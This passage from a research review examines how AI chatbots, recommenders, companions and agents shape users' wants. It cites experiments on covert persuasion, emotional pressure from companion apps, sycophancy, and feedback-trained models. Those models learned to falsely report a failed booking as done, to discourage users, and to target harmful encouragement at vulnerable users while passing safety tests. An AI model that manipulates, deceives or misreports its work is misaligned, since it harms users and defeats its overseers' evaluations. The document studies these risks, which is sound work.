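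The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread), and the eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034. If the policy were on a ballot, these shifts would be equivalent to 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The 1-point shift is too small to tell apart from zero.

An earlier paper that Kalla co-wrote, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the gap. It uses an old distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Most users of the covert chatbot received very little of the message. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on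 jobs and money and had added features to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention basic income, the relevant sentences came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Getting users to accept the message was also a problem. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded. The covert and open effects aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect up to eight weeks after a remark. Still, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one among people who had given the chatbot an opening on the subject within the previous day.

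A company could tell its chatbot to push harder, but people would be more likely to notice. Even this restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the service biased and less willing to keep using it. This is good evidence that an AI company can't easily change public opinion in a country by adding remarks to conversations about unrelated topics.

The experiment doesn't show that hidden persuasion is always weak, because it varied the amount of argument and the attention people paid to it as well as whether the AI hid its purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, hid the purpose but kept people's attention on the subject. They secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it. Of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored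 titles near the top, 22.4 per cent picked a sponsored title, about what chance would produce. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2 per cent did. Telling people about the promotion and labelling the books didn't reduce this share by a statistically significant amount.

When instructed to hide what it was doing, the chatbot still got 40.7 per cent of people to choose a sponsored book, and only about one in seven of them noticed any bias. The chatbot's hidden aim scored about 0.18 on the scale used for the town, which is far below the imaginary adviser's 0.90 but a lot for one short conversation.

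These were choices, and the wants behind them can't have been strong, since around two-thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. Most of them presumably arrived without a view on which book they wanted, so the chatbot gave them a preference rather than changing one they already had. But people face many other decisions without a settled view, including some important ones. For example, few residents have a settled opinion about reservoirs before somebody proposes one.

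The two experiments differ in what people came to talk about. The voters wanted help with something else, so the chatbot could try to persuade them only when the conversation allowed it, whereas the readers had asked which book to choose. The town's adviser is like the chatbot in the book experiment, because residents spend weeks asking it about the issue they'll vote on. The same is true of any AI system that people consult about a decision they're about to make.

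Writing assistants can also influence opinions through the text they suggest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. This changed the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The survey is weak evidence of a lasting change in what people want, because it measured an attitude straight after the task, on a topic that few people feel strongly about.

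*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who stop searching their own memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating the assistant's suggestions. If this account is right, an assistant can influence what somebody thinks without arguing, just by showing a suggestion before the writer has come up with a different idea.

### Changing what people see

Ranking systems can also influence people without making arguments. They select and order what people see, which affects far more of most people's day than political conversations with chatbots do. For some years, though, the best experiments suggested that this curation had little effect on politics. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms,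 but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suspected that switching a feed algorithm off might be the wrong way to test its effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could separately study the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

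Turning the algorithmic feed on moved people's attitudes in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, but turning it off had no detectable effect on their politics. Users who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration, inflation and crime. The questions about priorities come closest to measuring wants, because they ask what people would like the government to deal with first. These users were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president. The feed had no effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

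The explanation seems to be that the algorithm changed whom people follow. It showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists, so they would have kept seeing the posts even in a chronological feed. Switching off the algorithm came too late to help, which matters for control because an off switch is an obvious remedy for a system that shapes wants.

The positive result rests on about 1,200 people, because only about a quarter of the users started with a chronological feed. They had chosen that setting themselves and may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and X may have changed its algorithm since 2023.

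In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's algorithm on and edited its output. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, it moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. A total of 1,256 people completed the study. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

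The researchers estimated that the two-degree change was equivalent to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a larger trial with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, also found that alternative rankings had a statistically significant effect on polarization. But both trials mainly measured how people feel towards each other rather than which outcomes they favour, and a voter can come to like her opponents more while still wanting to defeat them.

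### What lasts

Most of these effects shrink quickly. The table shows the effects that researchers measured again later. The social media row comes from a preliminary test in which Velez and colleagues told users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, chats with GPT-4o in 2024–25 | Agreement with a policy | Full effect | 36–42% of it after a month |
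| Velez and colleagues, chats praising social media | Attitude to social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | Agreement with a policy, after talking to AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| The same experiments | Agreement with a policy, after talking to a human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
| The same team's charity experiment | Donation after talking to AI | 21.3% of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect on a new donation after 4.5 months |
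| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Anger, from 0 to 100 | 5 points lower while using the feed | Not detectable in the final survey |

The table gives little reason to think that a chatbot can permanently transform what a person wants in 15 minutes. The effect that remained after most of a year was 1.9 points, and given the margin of error it could be as little as 0.4. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that an AI instructed to strengthen those views could do so. Weakening what people want may therefore be easier than strengthening it.

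This is more reassuring for the yearly vote on the meadow than for the single vote on the valley, where the adviser needs to change what people want only until polling day.

Fading also matters less if the persuasion continues. Suppose somebody has one open conversation a month, each conversation moves her 10 points, and 40 per cent of her total shift remains when the next one begins. She has moved 14 points after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and she settles at about 17 just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. These figures depend on the tenth conversation working as well as the first, which is doubtful, and on her never hearing the other side.

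The model may also be wrong about how effects fade. If 60 per cent of an effect disappeared every month, practically nothing would remain after ten months, yet about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained in the experiments with debaters. The two sets of experiments used different AI models and people, so their results can't simply be combined, but they suggest that an effect fades fast at first and then leaves a small residue. Nobody knows whether such residues add up over hundreds of conversations. In the only long trial of repeated persuasion, the one with the covert chatbot, there was no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. But the trial used tiny amounts of persuasion, and the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the effect was already so small.

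Years of exposure could also have effects that don't appear within weeks. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. People may also come to trust an assistant more, or to rely on an AI companion in ways that no paid survey reproduces. A shift too small to matter in one person could matter a good deal if the same system produced it in millions of people.

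Longer trials would help, but they need a comparison group, which becomes harder to find as time passes. When the X experiment began, three-quarters of its users were already on the algorithmic feed, which the platform had introduced in 2016. The researchers could compare those they switched to a chronological feed with those who stayed on the algorithmic one, but they had no way to measure what either group would have wanted if they had never used the algorithm.

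## What do AI companions and assistants do to the wants of people who rely on them?

Most of the persuasion experiments tested one conversation with an unfamiliar system, but someone who relies on an assistant may talk to it every evening. It may store what she tells it about her health, job and marriage. She may grow fond of it, and it may flatter her. After a while she may ask it to draft her messages, then to decide what they should say, and finally to send them, all without the assistant arguing for anything.

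*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. They mostly used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that storing a lot about someone does not make an AI system better at influencing her, though that is an obvious worry. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for a model without access, but they liked it no more and felt no better after a month. This fits the finding that personal information adds less than a point to political persuasion. A warm manner may matter more than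 actual knowledge. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version thought it considerably more personalised than those with a cold one did.

### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out again). The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel driven to play long after the pleasure has gone. Wanting in this sense is directed at an activity, so it is narrower than a preference among outcomes, though it can lead to one.

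Kirk and colleagues tested whether AI companionship could separate the two. In an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with befriending the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths, they made five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and claimed lived experience. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

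At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Participants became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. They also felt less understood by the AI over time.

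In the study, 23 per cent of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. "Wanting" here means sadness when a conversation ended, which rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The figure also covers every version of the AI, including the cold ones. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects rather than politics, it was one more in every 11.

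Using a relationship-seeking version for a month also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points out of 100, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If a company responds by offering more companionship, it will be satisfying a want that its own product helped shape. That would be self-ratifying control on a small scale, although nobody followed these people for long enough to know whether the intention lasted.

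The most relationship-seeking version of the AI put people off. Enjoyment and attachment both peaked with a moderate version, which was somewhat warmer than the typical model released in 2025.

### Does it make people less lonely?

A person might reasonably want a companion she enjoys less than she used to, if it does her good. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood a little right after a conversation, but after four weeks it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

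*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At the end they were slightly less lonely on average, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

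The result that drew the most attention was that heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. They had registered their questions about these effects in advance, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Allowing for time spent, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

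All these differences were small, and the average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day. The results are therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

### Staying after saying goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most gain when people stay longer. To study what happens when a user tries to leave, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion, and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app.

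On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the companion would suffer, and some offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hadn't seen. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used no emotional pressure, so companion apps evidently don't have to use it.

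The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. When the companion simply said goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Pleas and threats also kept people chatting, but not for as long. Curiosity explained the extra time when the companion hinted that it had something left to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of pressure. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time.

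Among those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they intended to leave. The companion had delayed them without changing what they wanted, often because they were too polite to leave mid-conversation. The hint, however, gives someone a new want, to hear the one more thing, and then satisfies it. But a minute and a half is a small loss of control, and the tactic is risky for the company, because people who recognised manipulation in a further experiment were more inclined to abandon the app.

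### Advice that agrees with the person asking

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate its users excessively. A sycophantic chatbot may accept a user's wrong answer, but its approval of the user's own conduct matters more here. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

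In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to say they would return to it. In a related experiment with the same advice, some people were told that a human had written it. They rated the advice more highly than people who thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement of the quarrel no more.

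Mending a friendship is an outcome, so the chatbot changed which outcomes people wanted. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version of the chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The half-point gap could therefore mean that endorsement made people less willing to mend the friendship, that disapproval made them more willing, or both. If disapproval contributed, the gap is also evidence of benefit, since a chatbot that mentions the other person's side can help someone see what she would rather do. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the rest.

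Sycophancy also differs from the influence in the town's vote, because a sycophantic adviser takes its aim from the user rather than having its own. It resembles the imagined advisers that backed whatever their town first leaned towards, so that the first leaning almost completely determined the result. Someone who consults such a system gets her way at least as often as before, but she loses a chance to reconsider. She may not notice the loss, because participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

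### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of AI, rather than its effects on people recruited for experiments. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest he cares about. Or his beliefs and judgement might be sound, but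 the comment he asks the assistant to write to the planners doesn't express his position.

A transcript seldom reveals what somebody values, so the researchers looked mainly for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these results. A conversation in which someone hands every moral question to the assistant counts, whether or not the answers suit that person. Claude models classified the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats. The researchers looked separately for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or action on a false belief. The table combines their figures with the rates for milder cases that Anthropic published in its summary of the study.

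| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would imply about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Such potential was also more common where users were attached to Claude, relied on it, treated it as an authority or were in a vulnerable state.

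Users usually asked for the responses they got. In the severe cases about beliefs, people suspected that someone was stalking them or that they had a divine mission, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. In conversations about values, they asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and accepted Claude's judgment. In conversations about actions, they asked for the exact words to send to a lover or a relative, sent them, and came back for the next instruction. Some immediately regretted sending the messages, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me".

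Among chats that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had actually made a judgement or taken an action against her own values, but stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant has distorted what someone thinks.

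These rates are uncertain for several reasons. The researchers report that Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a "severe" case "moderate" still counts as a match. They saw only single conversations, so they missed anything that built up over months, and people who regret a message often don't go back and tell the assistant. For this reason, the researchers consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound. Moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

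The empty cell in the table needs the most careful reading, because the main sign of a distorted value judgement was that the user later recognised it. Someone whose values had shifted completely would have nothing to regret, so the cell would be empty whether such distortion never happened or was always complete. Chin and colleagues' test for conflicting goals can't distinguish these two possibilities either.

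Transcripts don't usually show whether people act on the advice they get. But *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Sharma and colleagues add that Luettgau's team found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. In another experiment that *Tailored to you* describes, however, few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

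### Agents that act and buy

An assistant that only talks leaves the last step, such as sending an email or paying, to its user. A personal agent can take that step too if its user gives it access to her email and a way to pay.

An agent can follow its owner's instructions perfectly and still make her less likely to change them. Suppose Leila commutes to a job in the city and buys a train ticket every month. Each payment has a one-in-ten chance of making her think about whether she still wants the job. The chance that she reconsiders at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. Now she tells an agent to keep her travel costs down. It finds that an annual ticket is cheaper, asks her once to confirm, and buys it. If that question is as likely to make her think as a monthly payment was, her chance of reconsidering that year falls to 10 per cent.

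The figures are invented, but the mechanism works without persuasion or bad intent. Chin and colleagues describe pursuing a goal as a loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. When an agent runs the whole loop, many of the facts that might have led its owner to drop the goal reach the agent instead. If Leila's agent also handles her email, it may file a recruiter's message under advertising. The annual ticket also makes leaving more expensive.

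Leila passes the counterfactual test throughout. Had she wanted a different job, she would have told the agent, and it would have asked for a refund. She also seems to have what Pettit calls virtual control, because she would step in if the arrangement stopped giving her what she prefers. But she would first have to notice that it had, and she would probably notice an overpriced ticket but not that she had stopped asking herself about the job.

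How the agent gets its goals also matters. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes customisation, where the user chooses the settings, from personalisation, where the system adapts to what it infers about the user. A setting stays as Leila left it until she changes it. The system can update an inference without her, but it relies on her past behaviour, and a woman who has commuted for six years looks to the system like someone who wants to commute. Either way, the agent may go on serving a want that she would have given up.

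Delegation can widen her choices too. Someone who no longer spends Sundays comparing fares has more time to think about her career. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't have to disempower people, since those who navigate by satellite lose little by being unable to steer by the stars. They also suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users. Suppose Leila's agent asked her once a year whether she still wanted the job, and told her what else was available. She would be as likely to reconsider as before if the question made her think just 70% of the time or so. But the agent would be choosing which jobs to show her, and she might have no settled view of them, like the readers who asked a chatbot to help them pick a book.

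## Why would an AI system shape the wants it is meant to satisfy?

A company that wants satisfied users usually trains its AI system to score higher on some sign of satisfaction, such as clicks, playing time or ratings. The system can raise its score by serving people's wants better or by changing those wants into ones that are easier to serve, and the company can't tell from the score which it has done.

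Suppose a music service earns a point each time a listener, Tom, finishes a track it recommends. Tom's taste is varied and therefore hard to predict, and by serving it as well as it can, the service earns 6 points a day, or 60 over ten days. It could instead play him only one style of dance music. He finishes just two tracks a day at first, but after three days he has come to like the style and cares less for everything else. This narrow taste is easy to serve, so the service earns 9 points on each of the remaining seven days, for a total of 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69.

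The figures are invented. Nobody deceives Tom in this example, and by the end he really enjoys what he hears more than before. But by his original taste, the dance music was worth 2 points a day throughout, for a total of 20 points against 60.

Narrowing Tom's taste also raises the service's total only over a long enough period. The service loses 4 points a day for three days and then gains 3 points a day, so it breaks even on day seven. If training compared one-day totals, it would always favour 6 points over 2. If it compared ten-day totals, it would favour narrowing, even if nobody at the company had ever thought about Tom's taste.

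### Does short-sighted training prevent it?

Scoring the system one day at a time therefore looks like an easy precaution. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether such precautions work. In the paper, an incentive is *present* when some behaviour would raise the score. It is *hidden* if the training method would not lead a system to adopt that behaviour, and *revealed* if it would. When a music service trains on daily totals, the incentive to narrow Tom's taste is present but should stay hidden.

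Their simplest test was a game in which a program can give up half a point in one round to gain a whole point in the next. This trade raises the program's total score, but a program trained only on the current round's points should never make it. Basic training methods passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Programs now often made the trade, although each copy still trained only on the current round. A copy that had given up half a point in the previous round had its extra point when the copies were compared, so it tended to survive.

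Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender and scored it on how accurately it predicted readers' clicks. Seeing an article made the simulated readers more interested in its topic, so their interests were bound to drift somewhat. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, so less accurate ones apparently couldn't improve their scores by shifting readers' interests.

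Simulated readers who disliked what they saw also came back less often, and the audience typically shrank to one type of reader. A recommender can therefore seem to get better at predicting what people want because the unpredictable people have left. The researchers tried moving each copy to a different environment at every step so that it could not benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

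*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-sighted recommenders in a later simulation. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Both recommenders pushed users towards those tastes, but the long-sighted one pushed much harder. It scored higher than the short-sighted one when judged by what users wanted at the time (7.49 against 5.71), but lower when judged by what they had wanted at the start (−0.08 against 1.99).

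Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the system would benefit from changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that real preferences are more complicated. Neither simulation measures how often commercial recommenders change people's tastes, but they show that a system can do it without being told to, and that short-sighted training makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Whose wants should the system serve?

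It is hard to say which plan was better because Tom would rank them differently by his old tastes than by his new ones. Most AI theory can't represent both rankings, because it assumes a single *reward function*, a rule that gives each step a score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

In their model, a person has a *cognitive state* at each step, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the AI does. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*θ. The AI's actions can affect both what happens next in the world and the person's next θ. The AI influences her if the probable course of her θs differs from what it would have been with the AI inactive. Because θ includes beliefs, influence can mean changing what she believes as well as what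 she wants. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every way of behaving that scores best on it influences her.

Their main example is a feed that can show conspiracy videos to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but watching it turns him into a believer, who rates each further video at +100. After three videos the total is +100. The original Bob would want the feed never to show him such videos, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. No way of running the feed is best under both Bobs' reward functions, so the designer has to decide which one to follow.

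A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a fault in each.

| What the AI maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward by the person's wants at each moment | It pays to convert Bob, because the believer's ratings soon outweigh the first bad one |
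| Reward by her wants at the end | It pays to convert Bob even if the AI acts only once, because his original wants never count |
| Reward by her wants at the start | The AI keeps serving old wants after she has changed her mind, and it pushes the poet into a life he hates |
| Reward by the wants she would have had with the AI inactive | The AI can't help her improve on those wants, and it may still push the poet |
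| Reward by her wants at each moment, but without altering their course | Doing nothing is often the only thing the AI may do |
| Reward from the next step only | The AI favours clickbait, which pays at once and loses her trust later, and it is less capable |
| Reward by one set of wants that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which wants are correct, and serving them may still change them |
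| The best result that leaves no possible set of her wants worse off than with the AI inactive | If those wants disagree enough, as Bob's do, only inaction qualifies |

The first two objectives resemble common methods. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement add up clicks, each of which reflects what the user wants at the time. Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare finished answers, so people may already have been flattered or persuaded by an answer when they judge it.

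The researchers also prove a general rule that covers Tom's case. Suppose a person's wants can change once, irreversibly, and the AI can cause the change. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, scoring each moment by the wants the person has at that moment always favours the change over a long enough period. This is because a permanent gain eventually outweighs a temporary loss, however large.

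There is reason to doubt that a better formula could escape all eight faults. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story can fit the same numbers and make the influence seem desirable. If the videos were instead swimming lessons, which Bob dreads until the first one gets him over his fear of water, most of us would want the AI to go ahead, even though the reward functions are the same. Whatever makes one influence acceptable and the other unacceptable must therefore come from outside the model.

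The researchers are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That hope is reasonable if an AI company examines how its system influences people, but less so if it looks only at the score.

### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users at almost no cost. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a language model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users then rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model towards well-rated conversations and away from badly rated ones,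 and repeated the cycle.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In one setting, users told the model they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. They liked being encouraged, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or sometimes to cast doubt on the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the ticket won't mind not getting it. This resembles Tom's case, except that it happens within a single conversation.

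In another setting, the model came close to creating a want. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The researchers set things up so that users who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. The researchers admit this setup is unrealistic.

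Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the drugs-and-theft setting with a mixed population. Only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It did the same when the descriptions did not call them gullible. The harm would hardly show up in an average over all users.

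The safeguards did poorly:

- The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. Harmful behaviour fell little, but the model did better on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.
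- They ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original, and those that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. But every user was simulated, and the models mostly learned to get good ratings from users whose wants stayed the same.

Work with real users has since confirmed part of this. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. They chose hearts because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant. In a live trial, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, or about 1.28 per thousand messages instead of 1. The largest increases were in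 role-playing, relationship support and companionship. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

In a trial by Han and colleagues, a model trained on users' approval began saying goodbye too early, because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent. The companion apps that pressured departing users to stay did the opposite, but in both cases the behaviour served the company's metric. The trial shows that training on approval can exploit a pattern in how real people give it, but it does not show that anyone's wants changed.

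In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, which may have contributed to the problem in combination with other changes. The programmer Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's explanation that the changes together weakened its main reward signal. The episode fits with ratings of Claude, where conversations that could distort people's beliefs or values got more approval than average.

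OpenAI's earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people later regret. But Tom was more satisfied in the long term, and the longer period made narrowing his taste worthwhile for the system.

Some researchers want models to adapt much more closely to each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled ratings serves an average user who doesn't exist and neglects minorities. She accepts that personalisation risks manipulating people and locking in their values, but thinks developers can manage these risks by keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Her criticism of averaging is a good one, but the proposed limits are harder to rely on. The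 model that targeted 2 per cent of users had in effect learned to personalise, and neither safety examples nor filtering reliably stopped harmful behaviour. Safeguards may work better on today's much more capable models, but those models may also be better at telling users apart.

### Scores, owners and side effects

In all these cases, a system shapes people, or could, because doing so raises its score. A system may also shape wants to serve the aims of its owner or an advertiser. The chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored books was following its instructions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that companies design commercial recommenders to benefit the platform by making users click, buy or stay longer. They add that when people change their behaviour, their preferences often follow.

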